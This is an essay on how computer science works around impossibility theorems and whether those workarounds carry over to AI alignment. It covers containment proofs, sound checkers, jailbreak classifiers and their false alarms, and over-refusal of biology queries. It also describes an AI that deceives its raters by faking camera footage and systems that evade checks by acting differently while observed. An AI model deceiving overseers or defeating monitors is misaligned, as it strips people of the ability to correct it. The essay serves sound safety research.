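# Where computer science's workarounds for impossibility theorems stop working for AI alignment

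## What impossibility theorems rule out, and how computer scientists worked around them

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method meets a stated set of requirements in every case. Computer science has many. The best known, which grew out of Alan Turing's work of 1936, is that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Yet computer scientists have built compilers that catch errors before a program runs, and operating systems with formal proofs of correctness. A workaround gets useful results like these by changing one of an impossibility theorem's requirements or assumptions.

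AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Several authors have used impossibility theorems to argue that nobody can guarantee the alignment of a sufficiently capable AI. The usual reply is that programmers have worked under such theorems for ninety years and still build reliable software. This reply assumes that AI is comparable to ordinary software, which may not be true.

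*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty results relevant to AI, not all of them proved, and sorts them by the source of the obstacle. Some concern deduction, meaning what anyone can prove or compute. Others concern what a learner can infer from limited experience, causes that cannot be distinguished from the data, goals that conflict, or computations that would take too long. The arguments against alignment rely mostly on the deduction results, and the survey concludes that these rule out only guarantees of 100%. Yampolskiy has no motive to play them down, since he has argued elsewhere that nobody should ever let an AI out of confinement.

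### One checker for every program

The proof about stopping, known as the halting problem, fits in a few lines. Strachey (1965) published a version in a letter to a computing journal, explaining that Turing had once told him the proof in a railway carriage and that he had promptly forgotten it. Suppose someone has written a checker, `halts`, that takes any program and correctly returns True if the program stops and False if it runs for ever. Then anyone can write this:

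```
def P():
    if halts(P):
        loop_forever()
```

If `halts` returns True for P, P loops forever, and if it returns False, P stops, so the checker is wrong about P either way. The argument assumes nothing else about the checker, so every candidate checker is wrong about at least one program.

Every checker gets some program wrong, but which program that is can depend on the checker. No single program defeats them all, because any program either halts or doesn't, and so either a checker that always returns True or one that always returns False is right about it, though both are useless.

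A second short program carries the result over to safety. Let R be any program at all, run in a sealed space where it can affect nothing:

```
def Q():
    R()
    unsafe_action()
```

For any program R, one can write a program Q that does something unsafe exactly when R halts. A checker that could tell for every program whether it ever acts unsafely would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. The same argument works for any choice of unsafe action. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof of the general result that no procedure can decide, for all programs, any property of their behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check by reading it.

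A sound checker never passes an unsafe system, though it may refuse safe ones. A complete checker passes every safe system. By Rice's theorem, no checker can accept every program as input, always return an answer, and be both sound and complete. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a checker that refuses everything is sound. An incomplete checker raises false alarms, treating some safe systems as unsafe, while an unsound checker gives false clearances, passing some unsafe systems as safe.

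The proof does not strictly cover real computers, because they have finite memory and one could in principle step through every configuration a machine can reach. But a single megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 configurations, so this exception is of very little practical use.

### From the halting problem to superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the second program to a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. They divide containment into two functions, Harm and Control. Harm determines whether running a given program on a given state of the world would harm humans. Control blocks the program if Harm returns True and otherwise lets it run. Their test case, HaltHarm, runs an arbitrary computation and then calls a routine that harms people, so a working Harm would solve the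 halting problem. To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. They conclude that the containment problem is uncomputable. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* publicized the result and quoted co-author Iyad Rahwan as saying that it makes a containment algorithm "unusable".

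Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. A locked box that permits nothing fails the second condition. They prove that containment without mistakes is impossible, and say that in the best case people must live with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. The proof does not determine whether those errors are missed harms or false alarms, and with a sound checker they are all false alarms.

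Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied within two months. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but disputes its relevance. CSER argues that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to assess particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also disputes the added assumption, since developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program too, but carries out only those they have some reason to. CSER acknowledges that complex AI systems may still be unpredictable in practice and considers this a serious source of risk.

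CSER is right on the logic, and a later result shows how much can be proved about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had illustrated the difficulty with the "busy beaver" problem, which asks for the longest-running program of a given size among those that eventually halt. They noted about 40 small programs, Turing machines with five internal states, that nobody had proved would run for ever. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled all of them in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. Their proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, which is enough to cover every case. They had no universal procedure, so they used specialised ones that handled whole families of machines at a time. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, one of which is almost 7,000 lines long. One of the thirteen enters its final loop only after more than 10^51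 steps.

The same work also weakens CSER's claim that writing a program unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Blanchard and colleagues report six-state machines that nobody designed. They were found by enumeration, and whether they halt is an open question that looks mathematically hard. Larger machines encode famous problems. One with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Another, with 748 states, halts only if the standard axioms of mathematics are inconsistent. If they are consistent, they cannot be used to prove that it never halts. So the reply that we only need verdicts on particular programs is a good one for programs that people wrote to be understood. It is much less reassuring for programs found by search, including neural networks, since training is a kind of search.

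### Eight ways around

Computer scientists have developed several families of workaround. Most working systems combine more than one of them.

- Restrict the class, and promise answers only for systems built in a certain way. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose this for AI: build it from parts with proven properties and force it to halt, so that questions about its behaviour become decidable.
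- Refuse when unsure, and accept the false alarms. Compilers for languages with strict type rules reject some programs that would have run without error.
- Rely on typical cases, the inputs that usually arise, and tolerate failure on rare ones. Moshe Vardi described an example in a 2011 column in Communications of the ACM: the method behind a tool called Terminator may itself run for ever, yet it proves that a large number of real-life programs halt.
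- Add an assumption, and prove the guarantee on condition that it holds. Perfect secrecy requires a key as long as the message; everyday encryption makes do with short keys on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that some computation takes too long for anyone to carry out.
- Randomise, so that no fixed case defeats the method every time. If messages can take arbitrarily long and one computer may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a network reaches agreement, but protocols that toss coins reach it with probability 1.
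- Approximate, and settle for an answer within a known distance of the best. Nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest round trip through any set of cities, but a fast method finds one at most 50% longer.
- Demand a certificate, finite evidence for a claim that a simple procedure can verify. Contributors spent years finding the busy beaver proofs; Coq, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, can verify them without repeating the search.
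- Test and patch: release the system, watch for failures and repair them. Most of the software on a phone reached its present state this way, with no formal guarantee of safety.

Each of these workarounds gives something up. The 2021 paper *Termination Analysis without the Tears* divides tools for proving that programs halt into those that offer strong guarantees in limited circumstances and those that apply widely but guarantee little. Melo and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off. A network with a fixed number of operations and an input of L bits can in principle be checked on all 2^L inputs, but this is infeasible when L is large. Even if alignment is decidable, a system may still turn out to be misaligned.

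*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats the restrictions these workarounds impose as the central issue. An AI that must attach a proof to every action cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long, and a monitor with a simple rulebook rules out whatever the rulebook cannot express. The paper also objects to Melo and colleagues' approach because a certificate covers one fixed system at one moment. If the system rewrites itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will remain safe after the next rewrite.

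That theorem, however, has the same form as Turing's. It rules out a single method that works for every self-modifying system, but still allows a proof about a particular system whose designers have limited the changes it can make. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such limits avoid the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. A workaround can still be useful despite such drawbacks. Compilers raise false alarms about correct code, for example, and programmers rewrite the line and carry on. It is still unsettled how large the drawbacks become when the system is a capable AI.

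### Christiano's worst-case method

Theorists also design for the worst case, the hardest input that could arise. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) describes how he applies this habit to alignment. He wants to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He looks for a training method that performs about as well as the alternatives and for which nobody can tell a plausible story ending in egregious misalignment. He alternates between proposing a method and looking for such a story.

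One of Christiano's sequences starts with an AI that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans that should rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan to quietly gain influence and use it to make the cameras show something false that the raters will like. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the method because it could.

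The repair is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. This fails if the AI's model of the world contains knowledge about events off camera that no assistant can extract. The next proposal is therefore to search only for models of the world that people can understand with help. The imagined failure for this proposal was an AI that reasons in terms of atoms, with nothing linking them to the things people care about. That scenario was inconsistent, because a computer cannot simulate in atomic detail a world that contains the computer itself. A milder version, in which the AI's concepts are merely alien to people, remained plausible, so Christiano went back to looking for a better method.

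When every proposal looks doomed, he can add an explicit assumption about the world and discard the failure stories that violate it, which is the fourth workaround on the list above. Or he can try to merge the failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would count as a second kind of success.

Christiano puts the chance of finding a strategy that survives this process at 25–50%. Much of his optimism comes from the track record of theoretical research. In a class of problems that he thinks includes almost all of theoretical computer science and mathematics, researchers can surprisingly often either find a solution or get a clear picture of why there isn't one. Some problems remain unresolved, such as P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Even there, researchers have learned a good deal about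 why it is hard to prove anything.

The track record is weaker evidence than it looks. Academics tend to pick problems they expect to make progress on, as Christiano notes in another context, so the record overrepresents tractable problems. Theorists also usually work from exact definitions, and he has none for a "plausible story", though he doubts that full precision is essential. At best, he expects convincing arguments for safety and some years in which people have looked for a failure story without finding one, rather than a proof.

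A later essay, *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, describes the method as a cooperative game between someone who builds proposals and someone who breaks them. It shows that the method also works with probabilities, because a builder who finds a counterexample far-fetched has to state the assumption that makes it unlikely. One commenter objected that researchers who keep dodging speculative dangers end up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space", far from simple methods that might have worked. The objection is strongest where an easy experiment could settle whether the danger is real. Christiano would probably accept this, since he gives about even odds that no big theoretical insight is coming and wants experiments to go on in parallel.

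Christiano's method avoids the obstacle in Turing's proof because he can choose the training method, and an adversary controls only the circumstances. Alfonseca and colleagues, by contrast, require a checker that works on every possible program. In a worst-case guarantee, an adversary is whatever determines the inputs or behaviour that the guarantee must withstand. It can be chance, an outside attacker, the trained system or the process that selects that system.

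### Where the comparison may fail

Four differences between AI and ordinary software could spoil the appeal to computer science's record.

Programmers can usually get around the rejection of a safe program by rewriting some of it, but rejecting a safe AI may mean giving up most of what made it worth building.

The system under examination may itself work against the check, which very few programs do outside of proofs and malware.

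Human values have no formal definition, so there may be no precise statement of what the system must do (a specification) for a checker to check it against.

And some failures are irreversible: after them, the people responsible can no longer correct the system or try again.

A workaround survives one of these differences if it still gives a useful guarantee when that difference is present. A checker that rejects every system remains sound under all four differences, but it does not survive the first, because a checker that approves nothing gives no useful guarantee.

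## Refusing whatever cannot be proved safe, and what the refusals cost

Rejecting any system that can't be proved safe seems like the natural workaround for dangerous systems, because a sound checker never approves an unsafe one. Its only errors are rejections of safe systems, so its usefulness depends on how many of those it rejects.

Rice's theorem implies that every sound checker that always answers refuses infinitely many safe programs. If it refused only finitely many, someone could list those in a table and have the checker consult the table first. The repaired checker would never be wrong, which the theorem rules out. Fixing false alarms one at a time will therefore never eliminate them all.

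Unlimited time doesn't help either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that decides whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. If a program does something forbidden, running it for long enough will reveal that. But a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may misbehave on the next. The paper proves that no method of collecting evidence, however long it takes, can eventually clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one.

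These proofs leave open which safe programs the checker refuses, and whether anybody wants to run them.

### The argument from cost

The case against relying on this workaround for AI runs as follows.

1. In ordinary programming a refusal is cheap, because the programmer can rewrite the code and submit it again.
2. With AI a refusal destroys value. Nobody can rewrite a trained network line by line to suit a checker, and an AI's most useful actions may be the ones whose safety is hardest to prove.
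3. Developers in competition with one another will weaken or switch off a checker that refuses too much.
4. So the workaround holds in theory and fails in use.

The theorems support none of the first three claims. Those are claims about programmers, products and companies, and there is evidence on each.

### What programmers do with a refusal

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, contains a checker of this kind. A facility called eBPF lets people load small programs into the running kernel, where a bug can crash the machine. Before the kernel accepts a program, a verifier follows the possible paths through its code and tries to prove that it accesses only permitted memory, releases whatever it locks, and stops. If the verifier can't prove this, the kernel refuses the program.

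In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that programmers had made to get past the verifier. In all 72 cases, the original program was safe. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits on complexity. In 22 others, programmers got the compiler to produce code that the verifier could analyze, sometimes by writing parts of the program in assembly language.

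Some of these repairs take up programmers' time and also limit what the software can do. BMC, a project that speeds up a common data cache by answering requests inside the kernel, was designed as two programs, but its developers had to split it into seven and limit the size of the data it could handle. Programmers also often don't know what to fix. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 refusals and found that 47% returned only a generic error code. A single error message could have as many as nine different causes.

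So refusals are not especially easy to deal with, even for programmers, and the 72 cases probably understate the difficulty, since a programmer who gave up would have left no repair to find. Yet eBPF has become the standard way to extend the kernel. People put up with its verifier because no other method offers the same safety.

Jia and colleagues want to remove the verifier, roughly as the argument from cost would lead us to expect, but keep the safety properties. Programmers would write extensions in a restricted part of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. The kernel would enforce the remaining properties while an extension runs, for example by using a timer to stop one that takes too long. This would require trusting the Rust compiler as well as the kernel.

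Pressure to refuse less can also make a checker unsound without anybody deciding to accept false clearances. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that the kernel's eBPF verifier can't be too conservative, or it would reject a large set of valid programs. Kernel developers therefore keep extending it to cover new uses, and its code has grown large and changes with every release. Any logical bug in that code can let an unsafe program through.

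Astrée, a sound analyser that French researchers developed and Airbus used on flight-control software, had a much easier task. It looks for errors such as division by zero and reading past the end of an array. In 2003 it proved that the A340's primary flight-control program, about 132,000 lines of C, contained no such errors, and it raised no false alarms. Rice's theorem implies that Astrée must wrongly refuse some safe programs, but the A340 program was not one of them. The researchers had to handle only one family of programs, written in a restrained style without recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and they refined the analyser until the false alarms on that family were gone.

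Many commercial tools give up soundness to keep programmers' attention. Bessey and colleagues, who built the bug-finding tool Coverity, wrote in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) that when more than about 30% of a tool's reports are false, people begin to ignore it and dismiss true reports along with the false ones. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Google showed a check during code review only if programmers found less than 10% of its warnings useless. Timing matters too. At Facebook, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), programmers fixed almost none of the bugs when they received them as lists for finished code, but fixed over 70% of those reported when the same analysis commented on changes they were still working on.

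Those thresholds apply to advisory tools such as Coverity, whose warnings programmers can ignore. The eBPF verifier is mandatory, and mandatory checkers evidently stay in use even when they frustrate programmers much more. Whether AI developers will tolerate a strict checker may depend less on its false alarms than on whether they can bypass it.

### Lists that admit enough

Airbus needed a checker that passed Airbus's programs, and had no use for one that passed every safe program in existence. Pérez-Acle turns this observation into a theorem. Let P be the set of all safe programs, and let O be the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, say because somebody needs them. The gatekeeper then needs a list A such that

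O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always answers can meet its obligations if and only if some decidable list contains everything in O and nothing outside P. It doesn't matter which other safe programs are on the list. If O is the whole of P, no such list exists. If O is narrow and regular, finding one can be trivial. His example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which anyone can recognise by reading them.

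The eBPF verifier works with such a list. How useful this approach would be for AI depends on how much of what people want from AI would fit on a checkable list, which can't be determined from the theorem.

Pérez-Acle also measured how many safe systems very simple lists leave out. He enumerated every toy system with three, four and five states, including more than five million with five states, all small enough for an exact method to classify. His list for safety includes only systems in which the forbidden operation appears nowhere. It covered 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, where a system's output must not depend on a secret, the list includes only systems that publish nothing, and its coverage fell from 35.3% to 10.9% over the same range.

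For safety, the fall occurs because a bigger system has more room for a forbidden operation that it never reaches, and the list rules out the whole system anyway. But these results don't justify extending the trend to AI. As Pérez-Acle points out, an exact method exists for these finite systems, so the figures measure how crude the lists are, not what is lost to undecidability. (For a third requirement, that the system eventually answers every request, an equally simple list missed nothing.) The count also weights every toy system equally, whereas developers can choose to build systems that their checker handles well.

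He advises people who write rules to prefer requirements that a finite record can show were met. For example, a record can establish that a program published a signed statement before acting, because nothing the program does later can undo that. A gatekeeper can therefore confirm every program that complies with such a rule. But no finite record can establish that a program will never leak a secret, and most of the rules people want for dangerous systems are, unfortunately, prohibitions of this kind.

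### Building only what a checker can handle

AI developers could write in a restrained style, as the flight-control programmers do. Melo and colleagues propose a version of this, building AI from proven parts. It works only if the operations that join the parts are also proven to preserve the desired property. Halting is the simplest example. One layer of a neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so a network with a finite number of layers does too, and it always halts.

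A filter is added to control what the network does. A judge function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system returns is therefore guaranteed to pass the judge. A false alarm now rejects one output instead of a whole system, which is a big improvement, though a system that kept returning its default would be of little use.

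The guarantee covers one output at a time. An AI agent works in a loop, where each output affects the next input, so it can run forever even though every step finishes. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This restores the halting guarantee but limits how long a task the agent can take on.

An agent's tools are a bigger obstacle to proving safety than its loop. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes present-day agents as a fixed language model coupled to a general-purpose computer. The model alone is bounded, but the agent can have the computer run a harmless program p and then, if p finishes, a dangerous program q. The earlier proof about unsafe programs then applies to the agent, so deciding in general whether such agents are safe would require solving the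 halting problem, however well people understand the language model.

So no filter placed between the model and the computer can block exactly the programs that behave like q. A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The agent can pass q to the interpreter as data, and every request it makes will be for an approved tool. Coding agents routinely have an interpreter because much of their work is running code.

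Limits on memory and running time make it decidable again whether an agent is safe, but deciding can take a very large amount of computation. Take an agent whose memory holds 20 entries, each with ten possible values. In the worst case, a verifier that can only observe how the agent responds must examine more than 10^20 situations before it can declare the agent safe. Reading the agent's full description doesn't solve this in general, because Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem.

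Two agents can be safe alone and unsafe together. For example, one agent might only send a number, while the other runs a dangerous program if it receives that number and otherwise stops. A system built from proven parts is therefore guaranteed safe only if the way of joining the parts is itself among the proven operations. Letting agents send each other arbitrary messages would not qualify.

A developer can still return the agent to a checkable class by leaving out the interpreter or tightly confining each tool. But the agent then loses the general-purpose computer that was its main attraction, so the claim that refusals destroy value is most convincing here.

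In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a checker can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but never all three. Exact solvers are sound and complete on small networks but may take exponential time. Faster sound methods certify behaviour only over a limited region of inputs. Statistical testing is fast and applies to any system, but it can pass unsafe ones. She places all current alignment evaluations in this last category.

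Part of her proof covers less than she claims. To show that a fast, sound checker must be incomplete, she counts how many inputs it can try. Her example is a classifier that outputs 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, and any finite set of trials may leave a gap where the threshold could lie. But a checker that can read the threshold from the file needs no trials. The three-way conflict still holds for neural networks, because verifying them exactly is NP-hard. A fast exact method would imply that P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect.

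Agarwal also trained a small network, with 32 hidden units, to keep its output at 0.5 or above over a square of inputs. A fast, sound method certified regions covering up to 49% of the square. For the whole square, it could prove only that the output stayed above 0.0002. This is discouraging for such a small network, but hard to interpret. The network was 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 in places. The method's bounds also get looser as the region grows, and working through the square in small pieces would probably have let it certify more.

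### Five thousand false alarms for ten dangerous actions

Developers of large AI models have no checker that is guaranteed never to approve something dangerous, so they use classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to recognise dangerous requests or actions. Classifiers miss some dangerous cases and flag some harmless ones. When dangerous cases are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless cases than dangerous ones.

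Suppose an AI service performs a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the rest.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99, or about 10 a day.
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.005, or about 5,000 a day.

Only one alarm in 500 is true, and the classifier still misses a dangerous action about once every ten days. Programmers begin to ignore Coverity when 30% of its reports are false, and here 99.8% are. To bring that down to 30%, the classifier could raise only about four false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of 0.0004%.

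*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) tested a system of classifiers meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. On 5,000 conversations sampled from real use, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) concedes that drawbacks like these made the earlier system hard to deploy. Its replacement flagged 0.05% of queries in a month's trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes correctly flagged queries, so at most 0.05% were flagged wrongly. The new classifiers need 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation. In about 1,700 hours of trying to break the new system, testers found one serious weakness, but no single jailbreak that drew detailed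 answers to all eight forbidden questions.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the imaginary service would have 500 false alarms a day instead of 5,000. That is real progress, but it doesn't show what a sound checker would refuse, because these classifiers achieve their low rates partly by letting some dangerous requests through.

The rate also depends on how much the developer wants to catch. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards cautiously and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this isn't directly comparable with 0.05%. The refusals also fell unevenly across users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Someone using the model to draft contracts might never have noticed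 the safeguards, while a biologist could hardly use it for biology.

False alarms can also hinder independent checks on powerful AI. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards refused some of their test prompts or sent them to a weaker model.

### When an alarm need not mean a refusal

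One could reply that a false alarm does little harm if it leads to something milder than a block, such as a second look.

Cunningham and colleagues built a system in which a detector checks every exchange by reading the model's internal activity. The detector uses very little computation, and it passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that uses more. Fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on end in a refusal. The detector can be very sensitive because its false alarms use only a little extra computing time.

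Having people check the alarms is more expensive. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the 5,000 daily alarms in the example, the service needs about 52 full-time reviewers. Only one alarm in 500 will be a dangerous action, so they may well stop paying attention. A second classifier as good as the first would cut the false alarms to 25 a day if the two made their mistakes independently. But both classifiers would have to flag a dangerous action to catch it, so the share caught would fall from 99% to 98%. Mistakes are seldom fully independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that their detector and a separate classifier agreed less with each other than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason the combination worked well.

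If a system may run whenever at least one of several sound checkers can prove it safe, adding checkers reduces false alarms without adding false clearances. So a developer who had even one sound checker could keep improving on it without giving up the guarantee that every cleared system is safe.

The other mild response is to hand the request to a weaker model. Requests that Fable 5's safeguards flagged went at first to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic considered this far better for users than a refusal. The weaker model's answer serves as a much more useful version of Melo and colleagues' default output. If the weaker model is safe with the request, the loss is limited to the difference between the two models. That difference may be slight for everyday questions, but it is large in professional biology, and Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for drug development.

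The same episode is relevant to the claim that competition will drive out strict checkers. Anthropic says that without a very broad biology filter, it would have had to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. Competitive pressure therefore favoured a checker that refused too much, because it allowed an earlier release. The pressure to refuse less came after the release. Within about two months, the company had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, cutting biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It reports that the new version still generally catches harmful requests. It has since applied the same kind of fallback to later models, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes.

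Fable 5 also had safeguards against some requests about developing advanced AI models, and at first users could not see when these were active. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that hiding the safeguards had let it ship quickly with very few false alarms, but that this was "the wrong tradeoff".

This evidence comes from one company over a few months, and from filters that mainly guard against misuse by customers. Still, Anthropic kept its filters and narrowed them, which counts against the prediction that a developer will drop any checker that refuses too much. It's harder to predict what a developer would do with a checker that blocked a large share of its most profitable work, because no developer has yet had to use one.

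Milder responses, such as referring a proposal to a second classifier or a human reviewer, can also fail. Suppose an agent proposes an experiment that no weaker model could have designed, and neither the classifier nor the reviewer can tell whether it is safe. The system then still refuses the experiment, but after a delay.

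## Relying on typical cases when the system may be the adversary

A problem can be intractable in the worst case and still be easy almost every time people need to solve it. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every formula would imply that P equals NP, and nobody has found one. Yet programs called SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, many of which come from checking chips and software, as Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) note in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*.

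Most modern SAT solvers guess a value for one variable, work out what follows, and carry on until they reach a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, the solver adds a rule that stops it from repeating the combination of guesses responsible. Nobody fully understands why this works so well. Industrial formulas tend to fall into clusters of variables with few links between them, but that structure alone doesn't explain the solvers' success, because Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that solving formulas with this structure is still NP-hard. Singh and colleagues offer a partial explanation by proving that formulas have short proofs if they split into pieces that a solver can work through in order, carrying only a short summary from one piece to the next.

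Solvers can still fail on small formulas. One family of formulas states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing. A person sees at once that this is false, but the proofs that these solvers can construct grow exponentially with n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes how AI disproved a conjecture that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. That result narrows the gap between theory and practice, but still no known method is fast on every formula.

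Termination provers have had similar success with an undecidable problem. They look for a quantity that falls with every pass through a loop and can't fall forever. In a loop that subtracts 1 from x until x reaches zero, x is such a quantity. Programmers usually have one in mind when they write a loop that should stop, so one usually exists.

The people who supply these inputs want the tool to succeed. A chip designer, for example, has no reason to hide a pigeonhole formula inside a circuit. The tools also fail fairly harmlessly, because a solver given a hard formula runs out of time and returns no answer instead of a wrong one. Many safety tests fail in a worse way. A system passes if nothing bad happens while it is being observed, so in a hard case an unsafe system passes. How much this matters for AI depends on where the hard cases come from, and there are four possible sources.

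- Chance produces cases without regard to the check. If a check misses 1% of dangerous cases in a fair sample, it should miss about 1% in use.
- An outside attacker searches for inputs that the check misses, or tampers with the system before its users receive it. A single success may be enough, because the attacker can repeat it.
- The trained system may know enough about the check to behave differently while the check is running.
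- A selection process may keep whatever passes. Nobody involved has to know about the check's weaknesses, or want to exploit them.

### Two million random programs

Pérez-Acle measured how often chance alone defeats a simple test. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they performed a forbidden operation at some point. His test runs a program for a fixed number of steps and passes it if it has performed no forbidden operation by then.

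| Steps the test runs | Unsafe programs it wrongly passes |
|---|---|
| 8 | none at the shortest length, rising to 30.2% at the greatest |
| 16 | up to 2.9% |
| 32 | up to 0.2% |
| 64 | two programs in total |
| 128 or more | none |

Most unsafe random programs misbehave almost at once. At every program length, the median unsafe program misbehaved between its second and sixth step. The slowest 1% took longer as programs grew, and the latest violation came at step 123. So a step limit that is long enough for short programs will eventually be too short for longer ones, but a modest increase fixes that. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions that used a small set of registers and constants. Every unsafe one misbehaved by its sixth step.

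These figures leave out the programs that his reference methods could not classify. Programs that first misbehave very late are more likely than most to be among them, so "none" is a slight underestimate.

For confidentiality, a longer test did not remove the errors. At 64 steps or more, the test still wrongly failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of the acceptable programs, depending on program length. The remaining errors were all false alarms, and nearly all had the same cause. The program published the same endless sequence whichever secret it received, but at a speed that depended on the secret, so one run was ahead of the other wherever the test stopped.

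A little design is enough to defeat the test completely. Pérez-Acle wrote a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program passed the test at every limit from ten steps to a million, and a million steps were enough to check every even number up to about two million. A similar program, which searched for a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

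### Programs that run their own checker

A program can do much better than wait if it has a copy of the checker. Suppose the rule is that no program may do anything unsafe within its first T steps. This question is decidable, because one can run the program for T steps and watch. Pérez-Acle asks whether a checker that is always right could be much faster than that. For any checker, consider this program:

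```
def d():
    if checker(d, T) == "safe":
        unsafe_action()
```

Suppose the checker reaches its verdict on d well before T steps have passed. If the verdict is "safe", d uses the remaining time to do something unsafe. If the verdict is "unsafe", d stops without doing anything. The checker is wrong either way. A checker that is right about every program must therefore take so long on d that d runs out of time before it can act on the verdict. Allowing for the overhead of running one program inside another, the checker needs about T steps.

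This is Turing's argument with a time limit added. Unlike in the original argument, the checker can succeed by taking as long as running the program would.

The program d is short because writing down T takes only about log T symbols. A machine with m bits of memory can pass through 2^m configurations, so determining all its future behaviour can require a budget of 2^m steps, and for some programs of roughly m bits the checker must use nearly all of them. In the worst case, a check before release can't be much faster than running the program in a sealed environment for its whole budget, unless the checker sometimes gives no answer or a wrong one.

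Pérez-Acle built these programs and ran them. He tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, at eight budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for its full budget was right all eight times, and also on 40 ordinary programs. The other seven cost less, and each was wrong eight times out of eight. They included one that ran the program for half its budget, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, one that refused everything and one that flipped a coin. (The experiments used fixed random seeds, so a program could reproduce the coin flip. It couldn't have predicted a fresh one.)

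A sound checker makes a different kind of error, which is failing to clear some safe programs. Suppose the program has no time limit, searches for evidence that the checker would accept as proof of its safety, and misbehaves only if it finds some. A sound checker never accepts such evidence, so the program never misbehaves, but the checker can't clear it. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program for each of four sound checkers, and each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker. An adversary of this kind can make a sound checker reject more programs, which is a drawback, but can't make it clear an unsafe one.

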